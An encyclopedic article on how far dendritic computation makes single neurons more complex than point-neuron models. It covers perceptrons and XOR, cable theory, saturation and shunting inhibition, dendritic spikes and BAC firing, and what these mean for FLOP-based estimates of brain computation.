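# Computational complexity of single neurons and dendritic computation

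## Neurons, dendrites and the point-neuron model

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, combines them and sends out brief electrical pulses. Most of the signals arrive on dendrites, the branching extensions that make up most of the surface of many neurons. Dendritic computation is what happens to the signals on those branches before they reach the cell body. Some fade or arrive late, and some combine to have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The standard mathematical models of neurons mostly leave this out and treat the cell as a single point that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is large enough. How much these models miss matters to neuroscience and to estimates of how much computation a brain performs, because many of those estimates start from the computation done by one cell.

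### Parts of a neuron

*Neuronal Dynamics*, by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides a typical neuron into three functional parts. The dendrites collect signals from other neurons, the soma (cell body) combines them, and the axon, a long thin fibre, carries the output away. A synapse is the site where the axon of one neuron meets the dendrite or soma of another. A single neuron in the vertebrate cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others.

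The voltage inside a neuron differs from that of the fluid around it. This difference, the membrane potential, is about −65 millivolts (mV) at rest. When a pulse reaches a typical synapse, the sending cell releases a chemical transmitter into a tiny gap. Receptors on the receiving cell detect the transmitter, and channels in its membrane open, letting in charged atoms that shift the voltage. Excitatory synapses make the inside less negative (they depolarise the cell), while inhibitory synapses usually make it more negative.

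One excitatory input raises a neuron's voltage by about 1 mV, while the threshold for firing lies 20 to 30 mV above rest. Gerstner and colleagues therefore estimate that 20 to 50 input pulses must arrive within a short window to make the cell fire. The voltage then swings by about 100 mV for one or two milliseconds. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the axon without changing shape. All the spikes of one neuron look alike, so only their number and timing can carry information. This makes it possible to describe a neuron by its input-output function, which maps the spikes that arrive at its synapses to the spikes it sends out.

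Most of this research is on the pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, named for its triangular soma. Basal dendrites spread out from the base of the soma. A thick apical trunk rises from the top towards the surface of the brain, gives off oblique dendrites from its sides, and ends in fine branches called the apical tuft. In the large pyramidal neurons of layer 5, one of the deeper of the cortex's six layers, the tuft can be about a millimetre from the soma.

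The biophysicist Wilfrid Rall gave figures for the size of such trees in a 1964 paper, collected in *The Theoretical Foundation of Dendritic Function* (1995). The dendrites of pyramidal cells and of motoneurons, the spinal cells that drive muscles, had ten to twenty times the surface area of the soma, and those of Purkinje cells in the cerebellum had up to a hundred times. Rall calculated from the density of synapses that one motoneuron receives between 1,500 and 20,000 synaptic endings, spread over the whole tree.

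### Three models without dendrites

A point neuron is a neuron model with no spatial structure. All its inputs are summed in one place, and it fires when the sum crosses a threshold. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) introduced the oldest and simplest version, in which each neuron has a soma and an axon, and every synapse is on the soma. Time advances in steps of one synaptic delay. At each step, the neuron fires if a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active and none of its inhibitory synapses are. The required number does not depend on "previous activity and position on the neuron", so dendrites have no role in the model.

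A cell that either fires or stays silent resembles a proposition that is either true or false, and McCulloch and Pitts wanted to show that networks of such cells obey the logic of propositions. They therefore felt free to choose the physical assumptions that best suited the logical calculus. They supported this choice by proving that several rival assumptions are interchangeable. For instance, if inhibition raises the threshold instead of vetoing the spike outright, another network of the simple units can still give the same results, though perhaps not at the same time. They proved no such result for dendrites, but people still argue in a similar way that several simple cells may be able to replace a complicated one, although the replacement uses more cells and takes longer.

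The perceptron added learning. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a whole network, in which sensory units feed "association" units and these feed response units. An association unit fires if the algebraic sum of its excitatory and inhibitory impulses equals or exceeds a threshold. Each unit's output also has a strength, which changes with activity, and so the network learns. Today the word usually means a single unit with an adjustable weight $w_i$ on each input $x_i$, which outputs 1 when

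$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n \ge \theta$$

and 0 otherwise. Rosenblatt wanted to show what intelligent systems of any kind have in common, and chose not to get entangled in the biological details of this or that organism, which were often unknown anyway. Earlier models did strike him as biologically unrealistic, but mainly at the level of the network, where they needed wiring and timing that were far too exact. His remedy was random wiring and probability theory. The cell itself stayed a sum and a threshold.

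Neither model has a realistic sense of time, and the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron supplies one. The derivation in *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of the online edition of *Neuronal Dynamics*, starts from the membrane. Because the membrane insulates, it stores charge like a capacitor of capacitance $C$. Because it insulates imperfectly, charge leaks out as if through a resistor of resistance $R$. An input current $I(t)$ must therefore split into a part that leaks and a part that charges the membrane:

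$$I(t) = \frac{u - u_{\text{rest}}}{R} + C\,\frac{du}{dt}$$

Here $u$ is the membrane potential and $u_{\text{rest}}$ its resting value. Multiplying by $R$ and writing $\tau = RC$ gives the usual form:

$$\tau\,\frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

When $u$ reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets $u$ to a lower value. The time constant $\tau$ is around 10 milliseconds in a typical neuron, so two inputs one millisecond apart add almost in full, while after 50 milliseconds less than one per cent of the first input's effect remains. The model can also take spikes as input instead of a current, as in *Voltage dependence of synaptic plasticity is essential for rate based learning*. Each spike at synapse $k$ then makes the voltage jump by a weight $w_k$, and the synapse's position on the cell is represented only by this weight.

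Brunel and van Rossum (2007), in *Lapicque's 1907 paper*, correct the many papers that trace this model to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque. Lapicque stimulated frog nerves with short electrical pulses and compared the results with a leaky capacitor, but had no hypothesis about how a spike arises or how the membrane resets afterwards. Richard Stein analysed the leaky model with random inputs in 1965, and Bruce Knight's 1972 paper on the firing rates of populations seems to be the first to use the name "integrate-and-fire" in print. A single voltage per cell was enough for these questions about timing and groups of cells. The model spread in the 1990s, when theorists turned to large networks, because, as Brunel and van Rossum note, it is easy to run and sometimes solvable by hand.

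Rall's editors also attribute the point-neuron tradition to convenience. The drawings of Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who mapped the brain's cell types around 1900, had made it obvious that most inputs arrive at dendrites, but modellers needed simplifying assumptions and then found them hard to give up. According to Gowers, Timofeeva and Richardson (2020), in *Low-rate firing limit for neurons with axon, soma and dendrites*, most theoretical work since the 1960s has treated the neuron as having one voltage throughout.

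A point-neuron model can be detailed in other respects. The Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks the opening and closing of the ion channels that produce a spike, but its basic version still treats the neuron as a single point, as described in a later chapter of *Neuronal Dynamics* (2014).

### What one sum and one threshold can compute

A unit with two binary inputs (0 or 1), each with a weight of 1, computes the logical function OR if its threshold is 1, because it fires when at least one input is active. With a threshold of 2 it computes AND, because it fires only when both are active. To compute exclusive-or (XOR), a unit must fire only when exactly one input is active.

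| Input 1 | Input 2 | Sum | OR (threshold 1) | AND (threshold 2) | XOR (wanted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No other weights work, positive or negative. The first row of the XOR column requires silence when the sum is zero, so the threshold $\theta$ must be positive. The second and third rows require $w_1 \ge \theta$ and $w_2 \ge \theta$. Adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 \ge 2\theta$, which is more than $\theta$ because $\theta$ is positive. But the last row requires $w_1 + w_2 < \theta$, a contradiction.

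*Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations* defines a function as linearly separable if some set of weights and one threshold can compute it. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, explain the name by plotting the four input pairs as the corners of a square. If the function is linearly separable, a straight line can divide the corners where the neuron should spike from those where it should not. For XOR, the two groups sit on opposite diagonals, so no straight line can separate them. With more inputs, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. According to *The XOR Problem*, a set of university lecture notes, 14 of the 16 possible functions of two binary inputs are linearly separable. The exceptions are XOR and its opposite.

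Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made this limit famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end. Papert says in an essay, republished by Daily Papert as *One AI or Many?*, that it showed only serious limits on single-layer networks. Two layers are enough for XOR. In McCulloch and Pitts's scheme, one unit can fire for "input 1 without input 2", another for "input 2 without input 1", and a third when either of the first two fires. This circuit needs three cells and two synaptic delays.

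A network of three point neurons can compute XOR, with two neurons feeding a third, so dendrites matter here because they might reduce the number of neurons needed. If the branches of one cell could do the work of the first two neurons, that cell could replace all three. Cazé, Humphries and Gutkin (2013), in *Passive Dendrites Enable Single Neurons to Compute Linearly Non-separable Functions*, describe pyramidal neurons as two-layer networks of this kind, able to compute XOR because spikes arise inside their dendrites. However, the model neuron in *All neurons can perform linearly non-separable computations* has a single voltage and no separate branches, and it still computes some functions that are not linearly separable, because its synapses interact and their combined effect saturates. The point neuron's limit therefore comes from adding inputs linearly, not from having a single voltage,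 and computing such a function is not by itself evidence of an elaborate dendritic tree.

### Putting the tree back

Rall objected in 1964 to two habits of modellers: treating all input as if it arrived at one point, and treating excitation and inhibition as plain positive and negative numbers. His alternative was the compartmental model, which borrows its name from chemical kinetics. It cuts the neuron into short segments and ignores differences of voltage within each one. Every segment has its own capacitance, leak and synapses, and exchanges current with its neighbours. In a simple version, the voltage $V_i$ of segment $i$ follows

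$$C_i\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -G_i\,(V_i - V_{\text{rest}}) + I_i(t) + \sum_j g_{ij}\,(V_j - V_i)$$

where $G_i$ is the leak conductance, $I_i$ the current from the segment's own synapses and $g_{ij}$ the conductance between segments $i$ and $j$. The last term is the one that a point neuron lacks. Delete it, keep one segment, add a threshold and a reset, and what remains is the integrate-and-fire neuron, which the teaching notes *Integrate and fire* accordingly describe as a single passive compartment.

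The segments have to be short enough for the approximation to hold. Rall compared a chain of ten segments with an exact solution for a continuous cable and found agreement within 2 per cent. Modern models are far larger. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) simulated a layer 5 pyramidal cell from a rat by solving thousands of nonlinear differential equations. They write that such models can reproduce nearly all the known electrical behaviour of dendrites, but that extracting general principles from them is notoriously hard.

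### Counting operations

The amount of computation a task requires is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A multiply-add, which is one multiplication followed by one addition, counts as two FLOPs. A point neuron performs one multiply-add per input, multiplying the input by a weight and adding the result to a running total.

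Even for a point neuron, the operation count depends on a convention. Suppose, for illustration, that a point neuron has 10,000 synapses and each receives one spike per second. An event-driven program, which computes only when a spike arrives, performs 10,000 multiply-adds per second, or 20,000 FLOP/s. A time-step program, which goes through all the synapses every millisecond, performs a thousand times as many, or 20 million FLOP/s, for the same output. Comparing a detailed neuron counted one way with a point neuron counted the other way would introduce a factor of a thousand that has nothing to do with dendrites.

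Estimates of the brain's total computation usually multiply the number of neurons or synapses by the computation each one performs. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so an error of one million FLOP/s per neuron becomes an error of $8.6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s in the total. Per-synapse estimates that count only a fixed amount of computation for each arriving spike treat the neuron as a point neuron, so they omit anything that synapses on a branch compute together. One way to correct for this is to apply a per-neuron multiplier, which is the computation required to run a detailed neuron model divided by that required to run a point neuron with the same inputs.

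The hard part is deciding what to include in the detailed model. Few would defend the point neuron as a faithful model of the cell, and Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, call perceptrons "dramatic oversimplifications of real neurons". But Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, still list as unresolved which biological details a faithful brain emulation would need. A compartmental model simulates every patch of membrane, even those that don't affect the output spikes, so the number of operations it uses may be a poor guide to how hard the input-output function is to compute. A multiplier measured on pyramidal cells also wouldn't apply to every neuron, since many, such as granule cells, have only modest dendritic trees.

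## How passive dendrites transform signals

A passive dendrite only conducts and filters voltage. Its membrane resistance and capacitance do not change with voltage, and the channels at its synapses open only when transmitter arrives. Many real dendrites also have voltage-dependent channels, but their passive properties still determine how much of a synapse's current depolarises the local membrane and how much flows to other branches. London and Häusser (2005) point out in *Dendritic Computation* that passive properties therefore help set the threshold for a dendritic spike.

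### The cable equation

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out the physics in 1855 for the planned transatlantic telegraph cable. Like the cable, a dendrite is a long, thin conductor inside a leaky insulator, and Rall extended Thomson's theory to branching trees. The derivation in Rall (1977), *Core conductor theory and cable properties of neurons*, follows the current through a cylinder of diameter $d$. Let $V$ be the membrane potential minus its resting value, at distance $x$ along the cylinder and time $t$.

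Current flowing along the inside meets a resistance $r_i$ per unit length. By Ohm's law, it is proportional to the slope of the voltage:

$$i_i = -\frac{1}{r_i}\frac{\partial V}{\partial x}$$

If more current enters a short stretch than leaves at the other end, the excess must cross the membrane. The membrane current per unit length is therefore

$$i_m = -\frac{\partial i_i}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{r_i}\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2}$$

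At the membrane, this current divides into a leak and a charging current, just as in the integrate-and-fire neuron:

$$i_m = \frac{V}{r_m} + c_m\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}$$

Setting the two expressions for $i_m$ equal and multiplying by $r_m$ gives the cable equation:

$$\lambda^2\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial x^2} = V + \tau\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}, \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{\frac{R_m}{R_i}\cdot\frac{d}{4}}, \qquad \tau = R_m C_m$$

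Here $R_m$ is the resistance of a unit area of membrane, $C_m$ its capacitance, and $R_i$ the resistivity of the fluid inside the cell.

The membrane time constant $\tau$ is the time it takes a voltage that is uniform along the branch to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value. The length constant $\lambda$ is the distance over which a steady voltage falls to 37 per cent in a very long cylinder. It grows with the square root of the diameter, so a steady voltage spreads twice as far in a branch four times as thick.

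### One distant input

For motoneurons in the cat's spinal cord, Rall's chapter gives representative values of 2,500 Ω cm² for $R_m$, 70 Ω cm for $R_i$ and 2 µF/cm² for $C_m$. These values give a time constant of 5 milliseconds and, for a dendrite 4 micrometres (µm) thick, a length constant of about 0.6 mm. A synapse on that dendrite 0.9 mm from the soma is 1.5 length constants away.

If the synapse holds its own site at a steady voltage, 22 per cent of that voltage ($e^{-1.5}$) reaches the soma, assuming the cylinder continues far beyond the soma. If the cylinder ended at the soma with a seal that no current could cross, 43 per cent ($1/\cosh(1.5)$) would reach it. Attenuation therefore depends on what is attached at the ends of the cylinder as well as on distance.

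Synaptic inputs are brief, and brief signals lose more. If the synapse delivers all its charge in an instant, the voltage in a long cylinder follows

$$V \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\exp\left(-\frac{X^2}{4T} - T\right), \qquad X = \frac{x}{\lambda},\quad T = \frac{t}{\tau}$$

After a brief input, the voltage at the soma peaks at $T = (\sqrt{1+4X^2}-1)/4$, where $X$ is the synapse's distance from the soma in length constants and $T$ is the time since the input in membrane time constants. The peak comes after 2.7 milliseconds for the synapse at 0.9 mm, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for a synapse at 0.3 mm. The distant synapse's signal is also broader at the soma, and its peak is only 18 per cent as high as the near one's, whereas the ratio for steady voltages would be 37 per cent.

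Neuroscientists long disagreed about whether such inputs matter. As late as 1964, the physiologist John Eccles held that synapses on remote dendrites were virtually ineffective, partly because he estimated membrane resistance at about 500 Ω cm². At that value, the synapse in the example would be 3.4 length constants away, and about 3.5 per cent of a steady voltage would reach the soma. Rall attributed the low estimate to an underestimate of how much current flows into the dendrites from an electrode in the soma. Several laboratories later confirmed Rall's estimate that the whole dendritic tree of a motoneuron is only one to two length constants long. The drop in peak voltage also overstates the loss, since a substantial part of the charge still reaches the soma.

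Branching makes dendrites harder to analyse, but Rall showed that a whole tree can behave like a single cylinder if, at every branch point, the diameters of the daughter branches, each raised to the power 3/2, add up to the parent's diameter raised to the same power. The branch tips must also all lie the same number of length constants from the soma. Lux and colleagues measured 50 branch points in cat motoneurons and found an average ratio of 1.02 between the daughters' sum and the parent's value, although other measurements showed the sum of the 3/2 powers shrinking towards the tips.

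But the single cylinder is misleading for an input to one branch. Koch, Poggio and Torre (1982), in *Micronetworks in nerve cells*, point out that the voltage from a current pulse can shrink by orders of magnitude more from branch tip to soma than from soma to tip. A thin tip has little membrane through which current can escape, so a small current changes its voltage a lot. The same current has little effect on the voltage of the soma or thick trunks. Two synapses on one thin branch can therefore affect each other strongly while barely changing the soma's voltage.

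### Neighbouring synapses

An open synapse adds a conductance $g$ to the membrane. Its current is $g(E-V)$, where $E$ is the voltage at which the current would stop and $E-V$ is the driving force. Nearby excitatory input raises $V$, which reduces the driving force.

A small patch of membrane with resting conductance $G$ shows the size of the effect. With a steady synaptic conductance $g$, its voltage settles at

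$$V = \frac{gE}{G+g}$$

Suppose that a synapse's reversal potential $E$ is 60 mV above rest and its conductance $g$ is a quarter of the dendrite's resting input conductance $G$. One synapse then produces a depolarization of 12 mV. Two at the same site produce 20 mV, less than their sum of 24 mV, and no number of them can produce more than 60 mV. On separate branches, the same two synapses would hardly reduce each other's driving force, and their effects would nearly add at the soma.

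Inhibition can interact more strongly. Some inhibitory synapses open channels whose current stops at about the resting voltage, so they cause almost no change on their own. Poggio and Koch (1987), in *Synapses that Compute Motion*, compare this "silent" or shunting inhibition to a hole in a water pipe, through which water escapes only when another source has raised the pressure. In the patch above, an inhibitory conductance $g_{inh}$ simply joins the denominator:

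$$V = \frac{gE}{G+g+g_{inh}}$$

If $g_{inh}$ is five times $G$, the 12 mV response shrinks to 2.4 mV. Inhibition here divides the excitation instead of subtracting from it. Stöckel and Eliasmith (2019), in *Passive nonlinear dendritic interactions as a computational resource in spiking neural networks*, used such interactions to multiply non-negative numbers in simulated networks of two-compartment neurons.

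In a dendritic tree, the effect of a shunt depends on its position. Current from a distant excitatory synapse must travel along the dendrite to the soma, and an open shunt anywhere on that path drains it away. A shunt farther out than the excitation, or on a side branch, misses most of the current. In *Nonlinear Interactions in a Dendritic Tree*, Koch, Poggio and Torre (1983) simulated a cat's ganglion cell, one of the retina's output neurons. They found that inhibition could veto excitation if it was on the direct path to the soma, overlapped with the excitation in time, and reached a peak conductance of roughly 50 nanosiemens or more. Poggio and Koch report that moving the inhibition 20 or 30 µm beyond the excitation made it many times weaker, as did placing it on a neighbouring branch 5 or 10 µm off the path.

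The result is a logical operation, "excitation AND NOT inhibition", which a dendritic tree could repeat on many branches. Poggio and Torre (1981), in *Microelectronics In Nerve Cells*, concluded that a neuron may resemble an analog circuit with thousands of elementary processing units. This is the upper limit of what the physics permits. It would require the right synapses to be within micrometres of the right places, and London and Häusser treated whether the brain targets them so precisely as an open question.

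Shunting inhibition was proposed as a way for neurons to detect the direction of movement. In the 1960s, Horace Barlow and Bill Levick recorded from ganglion cells in the rabbit retina that fire when a bar of light moves one way and stay silent when it moves the other way. When they flashed two slits of light in sequence in the silent direction, the response was at most half the sum of the responses to each slit alone, which suggested that one input was vetoing the other. The cells were also selective for direction within small parts of their visual field, so the veto had to occur at many separate sites, not only at the soma. In 1978, Torre and Poggio proposed that shunting inhibition on the dendrites was responsible. Later recordings from turtle and bullfrog cells showed this kind of inhibition.

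But a purely passive account is incomplete. In *Direction selectivity is computed by active dendritic integration in retinal ganglion cells*, Sivyer and Williams (2013) recorded directly from the dendrites of rabbit cells and found that dendritic spikes drive the cells' response to light. Inhibition on the path to the soma could still veto the response by blocking those spikes, since in Poggio and Koch's analysis the same rule about the position of inhibition applies to dendritic spikes.

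### The order of inputs

Inputs farther along a dendrite take longer to reach the soma, so the order in which inputs activate affects the somatic voltage. Rall demonstrated this in 1964 with a chain of ten compartments, in which the first was the soma and the rest represented dendrites at increasing distances. He activated four equal inputs at successive locations, each for a quarter of a time constant, and ran the sequence in both directions. The somatic voltage peaked higher when the farthest input came first, because the delayed distant signals arrived together with the later, nearer ones. Starting with the nearest input made the voltage rise sooner but peak lower. Spreading the same total conductance evenly over space and time gave an intermediate curve. An implementation in ModelDB, an online archive of neuron models, reproduces the results.

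If all four inputs were on the soma, reversing their order would change nothing. A point neuron can partly imitate the effect by giving larger weights to the inputs that are nearer the soma in the tree, because its voltage then peaks higher when the largest input comes last and has had no time to leak away. But it lacks the separate delay that the tree adds to each input. A passive dendrite responds to both orders, but more strongly to one, and NMDA receptors can increase the difference because their current grows as the local membrane depolarises.

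### Computing with saturation

Sublinear summation lets a neuron compute functions that are not linearly separable. Cazé and colleagues proved this for model neurons with only excitatory inputs. In such a neuron, activating another input can never switch the output off, so the neuron cannot compute XOR. The smallest non-separable functions it can compute have four inputs.

Take inputs A and B on one dendrite and C and D on another. Each dendrite saturates completely, so it passes on a 1 whether one or both of its inputs are active. The soma fires if the total is at least 2.

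| Active inputs | Plain sum | From dendrite 1 (A, B) | From dendrite 2 (C, D) | Total at soma | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B and D | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The other mixed pairs also make the neuron fire, as does any set of three or four inputs. If A and B stand for two colours and C and D for two shapes, the neuron fires for a colour with a shape but not for two colours or two shapes. No point neuron can do this. To fire for A with C and for B with D, it would need $w_A + w_C \ge \theta$ and $w_B + w_D \ge \theta$, so the four weights would add up to at least $2\theta$. But to stay silent for A with B and for C with D, the same four weights would have to add up to less than $2\theta$.

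In this construction, each dendrite acts as an OR and the soma as an AND. Every function that can be computed with excitation alone can be written as an AND of ORs, so a neuron with enough saturating dendrites can compute them all. In a computer search, Cazé and colleagues found that a neuron with just one saturating subunit and one linear subunit could compute all three non-separable functions of four inputs and thousands of functions of six.

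They also tested the four-input function in a compartmental model of the cerebellar stellate cell, a small inhibitory neuron whose outer dendrites sum inputs sublinearly in experiments. Each input was a group of 100 cells firing almost together. With the same number of incoming spikes, the model fired significantly more often when the two active groups contacted different dendrites than when they shared one. This difference in firing probability only approximates the table above. *Implementing feature binding through dendritic networks of a single neuron* (2024) cites later experiments in which stellate cells solved problems of this type.

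Neurons in the bird brainstem that locate sounds may receive each ear's inputs on a separate dendrite. They should respond when signals from the two ears arrive within 10 to 100 microseconds of each other, but not to strong input from one ear alone. London and Häusser describe a model by Agmon-Snir and colleagues in which saturation in each dendrite limits how much one ear can contribute, so the neuron reaches its threshold only when both ears provide input.

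### What passive dendrites cannot do

A saturating dendrite cannot detect that two inputs are active together and then fire the cell on its own. Suppose a neuron should fire for inputs A and B together, or C and D together, but not for any mixed pair. Giving each pair its own dendrite fails because two inputs on a saturating dendrite never have more than the sum of their separate effects. If both pairs reach the threshold $\theta$, the four separate effects must add up to at least $2\theta$, so A with C or B with D must also reach $\theta$.

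The neuron can still compute this function if each input contacts several dendrites, but the number of dendrites needed may grow quickly. A function that responds to any of $n$ separate pairs needs $2^n$ ORs when written as an AND of ORs. If dendrites spike when both members of a pair are active, the neuron needs only one branch per pair. Cleverer arrangements can reduce the $2^n$ figure, though Cazé and colleagues cite an example from their earlier work that might require exponentially many saturating subunits but only a linearly growing number of spiking ones.

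Passive dendrites also cannot amplify. The voltage an input produces is greatest where its current enters and declines from there. A stronger synapse can compensate only until the local voltage reaches the synapse's reversal potential. For the synapse at 0.9 mm, even a conductance large enough to hold the site at 60 mV above rest would raise the soma by only about 13 mV, short of the 20 to 30 mV needed to fire. Inputs on many branches together could still reach the threshold. In a long cylinder, less than 5 per cent of a steady voltage would remain beyond three length constants. For cells whose outer synapses are that far from the soma, Rall suggested in 1977 that at least some of the dendritic membrane was probably active.

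## Spikes generated inside dendrites

Rall was right to suspect that outer dendrites are active, and recordings over the next two decades showed how. A dendritic spike is a voltage event that amplifies itself. Depolarisation opens channels that let positive charge into the cell, the charge depolarises the membrane further, and more channels open. Dendrites can produce these spikes with sodium channels, calcium channels or NMDA receptors, a type of receptor for the transmitter glutamate. The type of channel affects where a spike starts, how long it lasts and how much of it reaches the soma.

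Nearly all the founding experiments used brain slices, thin sections of tissue that stay alive for hours in a dish. An experimenter can place electrodes on a chosen dendrite and wash in drugs that block one kind of channel at a time. But a slice has lost most of its normal input, so these experiments are better evidence of what dendrites can do than of what they usually do.

### Calcium spikes in Purkinje cells

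Llinás and Sugimori recorded from inside the dendrites of Purkinje cells (*Electrophysiological properties of in vitro Purkinje cell dendrites in mammalian cerebellar slices*, 1980). A weak stimulus produced a plateau, a depolarisation that held steady for some time, and a stronger stimulus produced large spikes. Both responses survived tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, so sodium could not be carrying them. Removing calcium from the surrounding fluid abolished both, as did adding cadmium, cobalt or manganese, which block calcium channels.

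The soma's fast sodium spikes did not actively invade the dendrites, and the slower bursts were larger in the dendrites than at the soma. This was evidence that the dendrites were not just reflecting events at the soma, and Llinás and Sugimori concluded that calcium spikes arise at several sites along the dendritic tree.

A later review, Llinás (2014), *Intrinsic electrical properties of mammalian neurons and CNS function*, includes simultaneous recordings from a dendrite and the soma of a guinea pig Purkinje cell as glutamate acted on the outer dendrites. The dendritic plateaus can last hundreds of milliseconds but usually do not appear at the soma. The calcium spikes do reach the soma, as slow rises in voltage that trigger rapid runs of sodium spikes. Llinás interprets the plateaus as boosting synaptic current.

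These spikes can also stay local. *Dendritic Spike Saturation of Endogenous Calcium Buffer* used a voltage-sensitive dye to measure voltage in Purkinje cell dendrites in mouse slices. Ten pulses at 100 per second to the incoming fibres near one branch depolarised part of that branch by more than 40 mV, but the soma and most of the dendritic tree by only about 20 mV. Roome and Kuhn (2018) found in *Simultaneous dendritic voltage and calcium imaging and somatic recording from Purkinje neurons* that Purkinje cells in awake mice also produce purely dendritic calcium spikes.

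### Sodium spikes, from the axon and in the branches

Researchers disagreed about where the output spike begins in cortical pyramidal cells. In 1993, one group concluded from voltage-clamp recordings that distant synapses could start spikes far from the soma. Greg Stuart and Bert Sakmann tested this in 1994 by recording from the soma and apical dendrite of the same layer 5 cell at once, as *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* describes. Whether they triggered spikes by injecting current at either place or by stimulating synapses, the spike began in the axon, close to the soma, and then travelled back into the dendrites. Patches of dendritic membrane carried sodium currents, which helped the spike travel through the dendrites.

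This result showed that the dendrites of pyramidal cells are active, but it also supported one part of the point-neuron model. Even when input arrived far out on the dendritic tree, a single site with a single threshold determined whether the cell fired.

A backpropagating spike shrinks as it travels away from the cell body, according to *Anatomy and physiology of the thick-tufted layer 5 pyramidal neuron*, a review of the large layer 5 cells. How far it travels can also depend on the cell's recent activity. In *Activity-Dependent Action Potential Invasion and Calcium Influx into Hippocampal CA1 Dendrites*, Spruston, Schiller and colleagues (1995) recorded from pyramidal cells of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and found that the first spikes of a rapid train travelled far into the dendrites, while later ones tended to fail on the way. Because backpropagating spikes reach the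 synapses just after the cell has fired, they can help strengthen the inputs that contributed to the firing. They can also change how the dendrite responds to its next input.

The same sodium channels can start a spike in a dendrite if the local voltage rises far enough and fast enough. A slow rise gives the channels time to inactivate. In slices of rat hippocampus, about 20 inputs to one oblique branch had to arrive within about 6 milliseconds to produce a response larger than their sum. Inputs that were more spread out in time summed linearly, even though the synapses were close together.

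A dendritic sodium spike lasts only a millisecond or two. It doesn't need glutamate to keep going, so it can spread beyond the stretch where the inputs arrived. But dendrites weaken brief signals the most, and a single sodium spike in a thin branch may reach the soma as a small, sharp bump, too weak to make the cell fire. In some other cells, such as the rabbit's direction-selective ganglion cells, more of the spike reaches the soma.

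### Bursts when top and bottom inputs coincide

The apical tuft of a layer 5 cell is so far from the soma that most of a small input is lost on the way. Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, found that a backpropagating spike can make such an input count. Working with slices of rat somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, they recorded from up to three places on the same cell. They injected current near the top of the apical trunk, shaped to resemble a synaptic input, and triggered single spikes at the soma. One of their cells gave these results:

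| Input | Response |
|---|---|
| 0.3 nA at the distal dendrite | 1.4 mV at the soma, no spike |
| Brief current at the soma | One spike, which travels back into the dendrite |
| Both, 5 ms apart | Calcium spike in the dendrite, burst of spikes at the soma |
| 1.2 nA at the distal dendrite | Calcium spike in the dendrite, without help from the soma |

The backpropagating spike had lowered the current needed for a calcium spike to a quarter of its usual value. Across 27 cells, the current needed fell to about half on average. Each burst contained two or three spikes at roughly 100 per second. Larkum and colleagues call this backpropagation-activated calcium spike firing, or BAC firing. The calcium spike arises near the top of the apical trunk and lasts for more than 10 milliseconds, long enough to drive the axon over its threshold again after the first spike.

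A point neuron could not easily reproduce this. If the model weighted the distal input by its effect at the soma, that input would add 1.4 mV towards a threshold 20 to 30 mV away. In the real cell, the input added one or two spikes if it came at the right time. The dendritic current worked best when it came 3 to 7 milliseconds after the somatic spike. When it came 10 to 130 milliseconds after, the threshold for a calcium spike was slightly higher than without a somatic spike.

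Inhibition can prevent the burst without silencing the cell. Larkum and colleagues recorded from an inhibitory neuron and the pyramidal cell it contacted. One spike in the inhibitory neuron changed the pyramidal cell's voltage by only 0.75 mV at the dendrite and 0.2 mV at the soma, yet it abolished the calcium spike and the burst in all five pairs tested, while the first sodium spike at the soma remained. Directly shifting the voltage just before the calcium spike did not change the threshold, so Larkum and colleagues suggested that the inhibition worked by shunting current. Stimulating many inhibitory fibres together could block a burst up to 400 milliseconds later.

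Larkum and colleagues proposed that BAC firing lets a cell associate inputs to the upper and lower layers of the cortex. The cellular evidence is strong, since all 27 cells showed BAC firing when the researchers injected current. The evidence with real synapses was weaker. When they stimulated fibres in layer 1 instead, only 3 of 10 cells produced a full calcium spike. In the others, the calcium spike was small or absent until the researchers added drugs that weakened inhibition.

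BAC firing is also not universal, even among cells of the same type. *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* compared large layer 5 cells from two visual areas of the mouse. Paired stimulation could evoke a prolonged plateau in cells of the primary visual cortex (V1), but cells in the neighbouring area V2m, which had shorter apical dendrites, lacked BAC firing even with a drug that reduced inhibition. *Spatially targeted inhibitory rhythms differentially affect neuronal integration*, a modelling study, cites earlier work in which pyramidal cells with short apical dendrites had weaker calcium spikes that triggered only one output spike. The study interprets a strong calcium spike as compensating for the length of the trunk. If so, some of the machinery in a large cell may serve to get distant signals to the soma, and the extra computation may be partly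 a by-product. Calcium spikes can also vary in size with the input, as they do in some human cells.

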